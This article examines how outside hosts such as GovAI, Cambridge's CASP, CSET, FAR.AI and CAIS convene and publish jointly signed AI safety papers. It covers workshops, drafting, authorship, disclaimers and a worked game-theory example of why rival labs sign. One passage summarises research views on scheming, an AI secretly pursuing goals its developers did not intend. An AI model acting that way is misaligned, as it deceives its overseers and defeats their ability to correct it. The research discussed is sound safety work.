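# Neutral convenors and workshops behind jointly authored AI safety papers

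## What is a convened cross-lab paper, and who hosts them?

Researchers at rival AI companies sometimes co-author AI safety papers, and an outside body such as a university group or a think tank often brings them together. In late September 2026, for example, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems able to do AI research could squeeze years of progress into months. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic. The paper came from a programme at the University of Cambridge, and neither company published it, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* for the technology site The Next Web.

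Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A cross-lab paper is one signed by staff of at least two competing frontier labs. The September paper qualifies through Pachocki and Clark alone, but the other authors' companies are harder to count. The economist Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations, and Eric Horvitz lists Microsoft. Dawn Song lists only the University of California, Berkeley, although Stan, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. No author lists Google DeepMind. The title page omits Meta, so company counts taken from title pages are best treated as minimums.

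All of them signed in a personal capacity, with a statement that the text does not bind their employers. The Hungarian news site Qubit reported in *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) that the authors stress this point. It is hard to know how much distance the statement creates, since an author's job is often why people notice the text. In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) described the authors as researchers and policy leaders "including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft". Qubit's reporter thought the list of names gave the document special weight.

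The September text is a position paper, meaning it argues for a view or a course of action and reports no new experiments. Chan and colleagues draw on figures that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released about AI R&D automation (the use of AI systems for the research and engineering that produces better AI systems) and recommend how policymakers should respond.

A workshop report, unlike a jointly signed position paper, is an account of a meeting that the host's own staff write, sign and answer for. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University hosted an expert workshop on AI R&D automation in July 2025 and published *When AI Builds AI* as a workshop report. The format allowed CSET to record that its experts reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or to level off, whereas the signatories of a position paper have to agree on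 wording they can all accept, or add a note that not everyone agrees with everything.

Hosts often run such meetings under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London international affairs institute where it originated in 1927. Participants may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it. This appeals to employees of frontier labs because others may not attribute their remarks to them. It also makes it harder to trace where an idea in a paper came from, because the people who know have promised not to tell. The author list shows that someone took part, but not what they argued for.

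The convenor, or host, is the body that picks the subject, invites the participants and organises the meeting, the drafting or both. A host is neutral if it does not compete with the participating labs. This is a narrow test, because a neutral host and its funders can still have firm opinions about AI.

### Gathering, writing and publishing

Hosting a convened paper involves three jobs, and a single organisation may do all of them or only one.

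A convenor's most visible job is gathering people. On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, hosted a workshop alongside a large academic conference on computer security. According to FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers attended talks and break-out sessions on how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about an AI system without free access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The organisers later put the recordings online and offered small research grants, but FAR.AI mentions no jointly signed paper.

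A lead drafter, who may be one person or a small team, usually writes the text that everyone else comments on. A version that the lead drafter circulates before the meeting is called a consultation draft. The order matters because participants who already have a draft can object to it but seldom start over. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was written this way, and some of its 24 authors qualified for authorship partly by attending a workshop on a draft. A paper can also be written without a meeting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about reading the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer, has signatories from several frontier labs but is not known to have involved a workshop.

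It is harder to tell who drafted the September 2026 paper. The title page has asterisks beside two of the 22 names, Alan Chan of GovAI, listed first, and Sören Mindermann of the Cambridge programme, listed last. Asterisks commonly mark lead or corresponding authors, so staff of the two hosts may well have drafted the paper, but this is weak evidence.

Publishing is the job outsiders notice least, although it determines whose name appears in the citation. GovAI and the Cambridge programme shared this job for *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* GovAI lists the paper among its own research papers and links to a file on the Cambridge programme's website. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, cites it as number 2 of 2026 in the Frontier AI Working Paper Series, which belongs to both organisations. Stan, in The Next Web, credits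 only Cambridge.

CSET is at the other end, since it hosted its workshop, wrote the report and published it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) comes close to this. Its authors ran a two-day workshop for 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, and then wrote the paper themselves. They report that the group reached "a general agreement" on how the risks might arise, on two thresholds and on four policy recommendations. General agreement is much weaker than 20 signatures, and the authors chose how to phrase it.

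### The kinds of host

Universities were early hosts. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005 and closed in 2024, studied large-scale risks to humanity, including AI. It worked with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) on the February 2017 Oxford workshop that led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Oxford's present group is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which is part of a university school for cross-disciplinary work on global problems and studies both the technical and political sides of governing AI.

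Cambridge is harder to sort out because several bodies there work on related subjects. CSER researches threats that could end or cripple civilisation, and it also publishes under its own name; Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states* covers its report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge centre, jointly run AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that aims to work with partners in policy and industry on the long-term effects of AI. The programme behind the September 2026 paper is CASP, which two of the paper's authors, Mindermann and the lawyer Christoph Winter, list as an affiliation. Sources differ on its full name. Stan gives it as the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, while the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* has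 Cambridge AI Safety and Policy.

Think tanks are a second group, though CSET, which is part of Georgetown University, could belong to either. CSET writes on technology and security for a policy audience. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began as an academic research effort, spent some years inside the Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that it was founded ten years ago. The report describes a research team that grew from 11 to 17 during the year and a mission of helping decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI. The report also describes work that should help GovAI know whom to invite as a host. AI companies ask it for expert input when they write their safety and security policies, and its researchers also criticise those policies, for example where a company's rules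 let it weaken its precautions because a competitor has released a risky model.

The nonprofits also bring people together, but for different purposes. FAR.AI's workshops are mostly technical. CAIS funds and conducts research, and it also campaigns. Its best-known publication is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

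Governments are the newest hosts. Britain set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Its staff also write papers with researchers from the labs, such as *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital and media industries, was among the bodies behind the April 2025 conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. A government body can be neutral in the sense used here, because it sells no rival model, and still have power over the companies it invites.

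The Frontier Model Forum is a useful contrast to all of these. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and the member companies fund it. Like the outside hosts, it brings together safety staff from rival firms and publishes documents on good practice. It trains no models and competes with nobody, so it might even count as neutral under the bare definition. I doubt many people would call it neutral, because the companies it brings together are also its members and funders. The definition leaves out who controls the host, which matters when a host's independence is in question.

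### The main cases

The cases below run from a 2017 workshop to a September 2026 paper. Most are cross-lab papers, and a few are closely related cases that help to show what the hosts add. One case had a competitor as host. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which covers how AI developers could make claims that others can check, grew out of a workshop that OpenAI organised.

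| Year | Text | Host | Workshop documented? | Who drafted | Labs whose staff signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Future of Humanity Institute and CSER | Yes, Oxford, 2017 | Brundage and Avin led | OpenAI |
| 2020 | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | OpenAI | Yes, 2019 | A small team under Brundage, then at OpenAI | OpenAI, Google |
| 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | GovAI, home of the first author | Yes, on a draft | Six lead authors | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
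| 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | CAIS | None known | CAIS | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | *Bare Minimum Mitigations* | The paper's own authors | Yes, two days, 20 people | The same authors | None known |
| 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | Yes, a conference | A planning committee, mostly academics | Several labs' staff contributed, OpenAI's among them |
| 2025 | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | None; lead authors at the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research | None known | Korbak and Balesni led | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
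| 2025 (workshop) | *When AI Builds AI* | CSET | Yes, July 2025 | CSET | None listed in CSET's summary |
| 2026 | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | GovAI and CASP | GovAI mentions none | Unconfirmed; asterisks beside Chan and Mindermann | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft |

Some rows fall outside the strict definition. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had signatories from only one frontier lab, and the Statement on AI Risk is a single signed sentence, too short to be a paper. The drafting column is the least certain of the six, because once two dozen colleagues have edited a paragraph, there is usually no trace of who wrote the first version. Workshops and publishers are easier to identify from dates, guest lists and logos.

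## How does a workshop become a jointly signed paper?

Between 2017 and 2023, four groups each turned a workshop into a paper and explained how in footnotes or appendices. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for developers to back up claims about their systems with evidence. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) studied how propagandists might use AI that writes text. Later that year, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) looked for ways to stop AI from causing dangerous misunderstandings between states.

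Only the 2020 paper and the confidence-building paper, which staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, are strictly cross-lab papers. The technical content of all four papers is out of date, so they serve here as examples of a procedure.

| Paper | Workshop | Participants | Authors | Authors on the list of participants | Months to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Oxford, 19–20 February 2017 | 36 | 26 | 16 | 12 |
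| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | San Francisco, April 2019 | 35 | 59 | 14 | 12 |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 | Two days in October 2021 | 30 | 6 | Not stated; the authors convened it | 15 |
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | No date given | No number given | 23 | No list published | Unknown |

The overlap figures come from matching the names on each list of participants with the names on the title page.

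### The question, the guests and the reading

The host picks the question, and the people who write the paper decide whether participants' objections change it. Miles Brundage, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of CSER, co-chaired the Oxford meeting, which was titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Some guests thought the biggest threat was the concentration of power in the few organisations that control AI services. Brundage and colleagues mention this view in an appendix and explain that they chose to keep to direct misuse.

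A paper's subject can also change after the workshop. The San Francisco workshop dealt with trust in AI development in general. After external reviewers commented on the draft, the drafters narrowed the subject to what Brundage and colleagues call verifiable claims, to avoid writing about matters the authors did not know well. This is a good reason, but someone who had come to discuss trust more broadly could find that the paper no longer covered their subject. Of the 35 people who attended, 21 did not sign, and their reasons are not on record.

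Once the question is set, the host chooses whom to invite. The San Francisco organisers first wrote a white paper, a short text that set out the problem and identified several aspects of trust. They then invited experts on those aspects. Afterwards they criticised their own guest list because, for example, fewer than a third of the participants were women and people of colour were under-represented. After the first round of writing, they recruited authors with other expertise to try to fill some of the gaps, but they acknowledge that the final group still did not cover every aspect of the subject.

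Many of the same people also took part in more than one of these projects. Brundage co-chaired the Oxford meeting, attended those of 2019 and 2021, and signed the confidence-building paper. Avin attended the first three meetings. Andrew Reddie was a guest in San Francisco before he co-led the confidence-building project with Sarah Shoker, who had commented on the draft by Goldstein and colleagues. This overlap is partly because the field was small, but it means the four papers are not the work of four independent groups of experts.

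A declined invitation usually leaves no public record, so outsiders who notice that a lab is missing cannot tell whether it declined or was never invited.

Hosts can also frame the discussion by sending participants reading in advance. The San Francisco white paper affected both the guest list and the published text, which includes several of its topics, such as third-party audits and secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer chip that keep data hidden from the rest of the machine). Goldstein and colleagues also sent their participants a white paper, and they describe their final text as building on it, the workshop and later months of research. The Oxford organisers mention no advance reading and began with background talks instead.

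Participants can dispute a white paper in writing or at the workshop. Because it sets out a problem, it leaves them more room to propose answers than a full consultation draft, such as the one that preceded Singapore's 2025 conference.

### Rules, sessions and notes

The Oxford workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers later published the names and affiliations of all 36 participants but did not attribute remarks to anyone. They report, for instance, a lot of scepticism about formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended) for complex AI systems. A reader cannot tell whether the doubts came from people who build such systems or from the lawyers and policy researchers who were also there, which makes it harder to judge how much weight the doubts deserve.

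Goldstein and colleagues name 23 participants besides the six authors. If the authors count towards the total of 30, one person remains unnamed. Goldstein and colleagues do not mention a confidentiality rule, and their account of the workshop does not attribute opinions to named participants. At both workshops, the host decided what outsiders would learn. Participants could choose whether to speak, and they could presumably ask the host to leave their names out, as some did at the confidence-building workshop.

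The host also plans the sessions, and that plan can become the paper's outline. On the first day in Oxford, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, focusing on risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon, participants discussed security domains and possible scenarios in small groups, then defences. The published report has chapters on scenarios, security domains and interventions, in that order.

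On the second day, a smaller group discussed what to do next. They agreed that someone should produce a research agenda, and they voted on which measures seemed useful and practical so that the writers would know where to concentrate. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of participants steering a paper rather than advising its writers. Participants who left after the first day could not take part and had to wait for the draft. Brundage and colleagues do not give the size of the group or the result of the vote.

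Little is known about who takes the notes at these meetings. The Oxford report rests "in large part on notes from the discussions" and on research its authors did before and after. A remark that nobody wrote down had little chance of reaching the text a year later unless the speaker raised it again when the draft circulated. Participants could reduce this risk by asking to see the notes, but none of the four papers mentions anyone doing so.

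### First draft and comments

The three earlier projects divided the writing in different ways. After the Oxford meeting, Brundage, Avin and some of the other authors wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and additional experts. The workshop's chairs therefore also decided how to present it. Brundage and colleagues thank the participants and concede that the paper could not capture all the participants' perspectives.

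In San Francisco, some attendees chose to join the writing. Specialists drafted the subsections on their subjects, and five corresponding authors, the people named as contacts for the paper, ran the process. Three of the five are not on the list of workshop participants. Participants who drafted subsections had real control over a few pages at first, but those subsections later changed substantially as authors and reviewers commented and the framing of the whole report shifted. A specialist who wrote about auditing could defend that passage, but had much less control over what the whole paper argued.

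Goldstein and colleagues limited the writing to six people from the three organisations that had worked together on the project for a year: CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms. Participants could not earn authorship by attending the workshop. Many of them commented on the draft, and the authors thank 11 other people for feedback.

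The lead drafters decide which comments to accept. A commenter who loses an argument can do little except refuse to sign, which matters only if the drafters want that signature. External reviewers had an unusually large effect on the 2020 paper, because the drafters narrowed its whole subject partly in response to their comments. The reviewers read only specific portions, though, and the paper as a whole did not go through formal peer review.

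People can also influence the text without signing it. Five participants at the Oxford workshop gave Google, DeepMind (by then owned by Google) or Microsoft as an affiliation, and none of them became an author. Two of the five, Tim Hwang of Google and Jan Leike of DeepMind, appear in the acknowledgements among those who commented on earlier versions or discussed the subject with the authors. The record does not show whether their employers objected, they disagreed with the text or they were too busy to do more. A reader who looked only at the list of 26 authors would see that OpenAI took part, but not that people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft did.

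The first two papers came out 12 months after their workshops, and the paper on influence operations took 15 months. By the time it appeared, two of its six authors had left the organisations for which they did the work. Goldstein and colleagues list as a critical unknown when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become publicly available, but they published in January 2023, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The long schedule gave participants more opportunities to correct the draft, but it also meant that events had partly answered one of the paper's questions before it was published.

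### Authorship, disclaimers and release

When the text is nearly ready, the host or lead drafter decides who can be an author and the order of names. Brundage and colleagues listed 26 authors in order of contribution. Ten of them are not on the list of workshop participants, and 20 participants are not authors.

The 2020 paper took this much further. It set a low threshold for authorship: contributing substantive ideas or work, including writing or reviewing a single section. The result was 59 authors, only 14 of whom had attended the workshop. None of the five authors from Google had attended. Without the authors who joined later, it would not have been a cross-lab paper in the sense used here, even though the workshop included participants from several industry labs.

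Participants can accept authorship, decline it or be named only in the acknowledgements. The paper's disclaimer determines how much they commit themselves to by accepting, and the disclaimers in the first three papers are meant to protect different people.

A side note in the 2018 paper's introduction states that not all workshop participants necessarily endorse all the findings. This protects people who attended the Oxford workshop but perhaps never agreed to the findings. The authors have less protection, although they admit near the end that there "remain many disagreements" between them, without specifying any.

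In 2020, the disclaimer covered the authors. Except for the five corresponding authors, being listed on the paper does not imply endorsing all of it. Brundage and colleagues explain that with so many people and topics, it was hard to make sure that everyone supported all the content. They added footnotes in places to clarify who was responsible for what. This was honest of them, but it makes the long author list much weaker evidence of agreement. For 54 of the 59 authors, readers generally cannot tell which of the paper's ten recommendations they support.

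Goldstein and colleagues took the opposite approach. They state that their report does not represent a consensus of the workshop participants and that any mistakes are their own. Six people therefore answer for the whole text, and the list of participants shows only whom they consulted. They also say they aim to show where countermeasures could work without endorsing specific ones, which makes it easier for six people from three organisations to agree. Of the three arrangements, this one makes it clearest who stands behind a claim, but it is the least useful to a convenor who wants to show that rival labs agree.

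An author who dislikes the disclaimer can ask for a stronger one or a footnote recording their disagreement, and can take their name off at any time before release. The host and lead drafters usually control the release, including the date, website and logos. After release, an unhappy participant can still publish a separate account, within whatever confidentiality rule they accepted. I know of no one who did so in these four cases.

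### OpenAI as co-host: the 2023 confidence-building paper

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab ran the confidence-building workshop together. OpenAI competed with some of the guests, while the Berkeley lab, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, does not train or sell frontier models. The heads of the two groups became the paper's first two authors. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) identify Shoker as the leader of the OpenAI team and Reddie as the founder and faculty director of the Berkeley lab.

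Confidence-building measures are actions that states take to make their behaviour more predictable to each other, so that a misunderstanding does not grow into a war. The term dates from the Cold War, and the classic examples are telephone hotlines between nuclear powers and invitations to foreign observers to watch military exercises. The hosts asked which such measures might work for foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Private companies build most of these models, so the hosts wanted the companies to take part alongside government, academia and civil society.

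The guests heard presentations and then designed possible measures in small groups. In the paper's abstract, Shoker and colleagues list the results as crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published documents on a model's abilities and limits, methods for marking AI-generated content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and safety tests. The joint exercises include collaborative red teaming, in which people look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it behave dangerously.

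The paper refers to the guests collectively, with phrases such as "workshop participants noted" or "some workshop participants", which give a rough idea of how widely people held a view but not who held it. One passage is more precise, reporting that two of the small groups independently compared the body that might be needed to oversee such measures to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organisation that inspects nuclear sites. Shoker and colleagues add their own opinion that the analogy is overused and potentially problematic.

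The writers also left open some questions that the participants had not settled. On incident sharing, for instance, participants asked which model behaviours would count as an incident, what would persuade companies or states to report one, and how anyone could check a report without exposing trade secrets or users' private data.

Shoker and colleagues made a large decision about scope in a footnote, where they left out cyber risks on the grounds that lawyers, NATO and the United Nations had already done so much on the topic that it deserved a forum of its own. The argument is reasonable, but they do not record whether the participants agreed with it or whether anyone proposed a measure for cyberattacks.

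#### Who was in the room?

Some participants chose to stay anonymous. The authors published no list, total or date, and they do not explain why. Officials were among the guests and may have had the most to lose from being publicly associated with a company's workshop, but this is a guess.

In the Oxford case, anyone can compare the list of participants with the title page and find the five people from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft who did not sign. Outsiders cannot do this for the confidence-building workshop, so they cannot tell whether Google sent someone who then declined authorship.

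Without the workshop's date, we also don't know how long the paper took to publish after the meeting. The only clue is a remark by Shoker and colleagues that the participants' support for collaborative red teaming happened to match a recent Biden administration announcement, which dates from May 2023. This makes most sense if the workshop came before the announcement, in which case the paper took about three months or longer. It could still have been much quicker than the other three.

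#### Who wrote it, and for whom do they speak?

Twelve of the paper's 23 authors come from the two hosts, five from OpenAI and seven from Berkeley. Two are from Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Michael Sellitto, and one is from Microsoft. The other eight include two from Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, and two from CSET. CSET credits OpenAI and the Berkeley lab with leading the project in a short notice about the paper under the names of its two CSET authors (Konaev and Lohn, 2023, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*).

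Two footnotes to the author list give the best evidence of who wrote the paper. Shoker's note credits her with writing, detailed input, research, organising the workshop and setting the paper's direction. Reddie's note lists the same contributions except writing. Shoker, an OpenAI employee, was therefore most likely the lead writer, while Reddie, the head of the university lab, helped decide what the paper should cover. Others may also have written parts. According to a general note, every author contributed by sharing ideas at the workshop, writing, giving editorial feedback and direction, or some mixture of these, so someone could be listed as an author for taking part in the workshop alone.

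After the first two names, the list is alphabetical, apart from one slip where Gupta comes before Favaro. This order hides how much each of the other 21 people did, and it avoids ranking Anthropic's two authors above or below colleagues from OpenAI. An order that doesn't rank anyone is probably the easiest for people from competing companies to accept. The Oxford report, by contrast, listed names by contribution and put Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, last of 26.

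The disclaimer protects the employers by stating that the claims in Shoker and colleagues' paper "do not represent the views of any author's organization". Anthropic's two authors could therefore sign without committing Anthropic to, say, sharing incident reports with OpenAI. The disclaimer also covers OpenAI, but it is less convincing there because OpenAI's team co-hosted the workshop, an OpenAI employee was the lead writer and one of the two contacts for questions, and the company published the paper on its own website on 1 August 2023.

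Unlike the 2020 paper, Shoker and colleagues' paper has no statement that individual authors might disagree with parts of the text. An Anthropic employee with doubts about the section on hotlines could try to change the wording or decline to sign, but had no printed disclaimer to rely on. How often anyone did either is unknown. Shoker and colleagues thank four outside readers for comments on earlier versions, so there was at least one round of revision before publication.

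Anthropic and Microsoft staff signed a paper that a rival had helped to organise and whose lead writer worked for that rival, so a cross-lab paper does not need a purely neutral host. Berkeley's role may have made signing easier for them, but no one from either company has said publicly whether it mattered.

### Meetings that end in a summary

Most of the steps so far are for getting signatures, so the process is much shorter when the host doesn't want them. FAR.AI and CAIS held their workshop on ways to verify AI development on 17 May 2026, and the host's account, *AViD Workshop 2026*, is dated 31 May, two weeks later. The three papers with known dates took 12 to 15 months.

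No one signed the account, and the participants did not have to agree on its wording. It attributes specific approaches to individual speakers. For example, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for rerunning an AI model on the same inputs to check that its answers came from the model the company claims to be using. The unnamed writer also made overall judgements about the meeting, including that proving which version of a model is running seems technically achievable and commercially useful. If this had been a jointly signed paper, a participant could have demanded evidence for that claim or asked for a qualification. The speakers are responsible for their talks, which anyone can watch on video, and the host for the rest of the account.

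The London Alignment Workshop of 2–3 March 2026 was larger, with more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts. FAR.AI's summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), published on 17 March, does not mention a joint paper either. It describes each of 34 talks. Eight of the speakers were from Google DeepMind and none was listed as affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic, although staff of both companies may have been in the audience.

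This format can include disagreements that would be difficult to fit into a single argument. For example, the summary gives one line each to Marius Hobbhahn and Christopher Summerfield on scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, called for research into how scheming changes with the way a model is trained. Summerfield, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, argued that current research on scheming may mislead because its methods are circular, and compared it with the ape-language studies of the 1970s.

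A host can also write a summary that reads more like a collective statement. In January 2025, Fathom, a US organisation that runs discussions on AI policy, brought 180 people from government, business, academia and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) refers to panellists by number instead of name. Its opening section lists ideas that Fathom judged to have broad support, without mentioning a vote, and puts the belief that the United States must lead the world in AI among the strongest points of consensus. Fathom acknowledges some splits, for example over whether to recruit skilled immigrants or train Americans first. It also printed lightly edited notes from the smaller workshops in an appendix, which readers can check against its summary. Fathom admits that many of the best insights probably came up at dinner or in the corridors, where nobody was taking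 notes for the report.

Participants in such meetings give up most of their control over the text but also take on less responsibility for it. The host can summarize the group's general views without asking each participant to approve the summary. CSET's 2026 workshop report works in a similar way. This may be the only practical way to take part for a lab employee who would need permission to sign anything.

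### Who decides what

| Step | The host or lead drafter decides | A participant can | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The subject, and whether it changes later | Decline to come, or argue for another emphasis | Brundage and colleagues, 2018, left out concentration of power, which some guests ranked as the biggest threat |
| Invitations | Who gets one | Refuse, usually without leaving a trace | Brundage and colleagues, 2020, invited experts on aspects of trust from their white paper |
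| Reading sent ahead | Whether to send any, and how much it settles | Dispute it before or during the meeting | Goldstein and colleagues circulated a white paper |
| Ground rules | What outsiders may learn about the meeting | Stay silent, or ask to remain unnamed | Some guests of Shoker and colleagues stayed anonymous |
| Sessions and notes | The programme and the note-taking | Argue, and vote if there is a vote | Some Oxford participants voted on priorities on the second day |
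| First draft | Who writes it | Offer to write a section | Specialists drafted subsections of the 2020 paper |
| Comments | Who sees the draft, and which changes to accept | Object, or threaten not to sign | Two lab employees who did not sign the 2018 report appear in its acknowledgements |
| Authorship | The threshold and the order of names | Accept, decline or take an acknowledgement | Shoker and colleagues used alphabetical order after the first two names |
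| Disclaimer | Whether it covers participants, authors or employers | Ask for a stronger one or a footnote | 54 of the 59 authors of the 2020 paper did not have to endorse all of it |
| Publication | The date, the website and the logos | Withdraw their name before release | OpenAI published the confidence-building paper on its own site |

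## Why would rival labs' researchers write under a third party?

Lab researchers rarely explain publicly why an outside body convened the joint papers they sign. The best direct evidence about their motives comes from a shorter text, "Pacing the Frontier", which staff of several frontier labs published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development if that ever became necessary. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Seventy signatories added public comments, many of which gave a reason for signing.

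These comments are imperfect evidence, because someone can sign a text they agree with without caring who organised it, and people who declined left no comments. The comments still help test the usual explanations for using a host: no lab wants to go first, a lab's own paper looks self-serving, the host does the organising, people talk more freely in confidence, and individuals want influence or standing of their own.

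### Nobody wants to go first

The signatories blame competition, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in his comment that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought that coordination would become possible once people at different labs, and in both China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied these comments and the list of names on the day of publication.

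In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A host can create common knowledge by releasing all the names at once. CAIS said its 2023 statement on extinction risk was partly meant to create common knowledge. It introduced the statement by saying that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. This may be a fair description of slowing down, since a lab that kept going while its rivals paused would gain on them. But a researcher deciding whether to sign a paper may be happy to sign alongside rivals and object only to signing alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A third party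 can help much more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because the players only need to be sure that the others will cooperate too.

Labs do sometimes go first. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access without waiting for anyone else. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly promised the same within days. A chief executive can evidently take a first step when he controls what it involves, but an employee who wants to publish a view about the whole industry is more exposed.

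OpenAI also had difficulty carrying out its matching promise. In November it named four outside organisations as "embedded assessors", but safety researchers objected that the assessors had narrow access and couldn't read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### An illustration: three labs and a host that holds the signatures

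This example uses invented numbers only to illustrate how a host could help. Three labs are deciding whether to sign a joint paper. If all three sign, each gains 5. A lab loses 1 by signing, perhaps because signing annoys investors or invites regulation. Each lab believes the other two will each sign with probability p, independently of each other.

If the labs sign openly, a lab that signs loses 1 for certain and gains 5 only if both of the others sign, which has probability p². Its expected payoff is 5p² − 1, so signing is worthwhile only if p exceeds 1/√5, or about 0.45.

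Now suppose a host collects the signatures privately and publishes only when it has all three. A lab that signs gains 5 and loses 1 if the paper comes out, and gets 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is p² × (5 − 1) = 4p², which is never negative.

| Each lab's estimate of p | Signing openly (5p² − 1) | Signing through the host (4p²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.45 | 1.96 |
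| 0.95 | 3.51 | 3.61 |

The two columns differ by 1 − p², the loss from signing multiplied by the chance that at least one other lab stays out. So the host is worth most when labs doubt that the others will sign, and almost nothing when they are already sure.

All of this depends on the host keeping an unfinished list secret. If the list leaks with probability q, the expected gain from signing is 4p² − q(1 − p²). A lab that puts p at 0.3 would expect to lose by signing if it thought a leak more than about 40% likely. A host with a record of keeping confidences is therefore more useful than one that only has a neutral name.

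The scheme also has trouble if two signatures are enough to produce the benefit. If the host publishes once it has two names, and all three labs then gain 5 whether or not they signed, a lab's signature matters only when exactly one of the others signs. If both do, the lab loses 1 by signing. Where p is the chance that each other lab signs, signing is better than staying out only if 4 × 2p(1 − p) > p², or p < 8/9. A lab that is almost certain the other two will sign does better to stay out.

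Even if the host insisted on three names, the two labs that had signed would press it to publish without the third, because each would gain 4 from doing so. The third lab would know this.

Something like this partial coalition has occurred, although the motives are unclear. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other AI companies joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The organisers published the call anyway and left it open for later signatures. Nobody has shown that the two companies hoped to benefit without joining. Meta has another reason not to sign, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch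 AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

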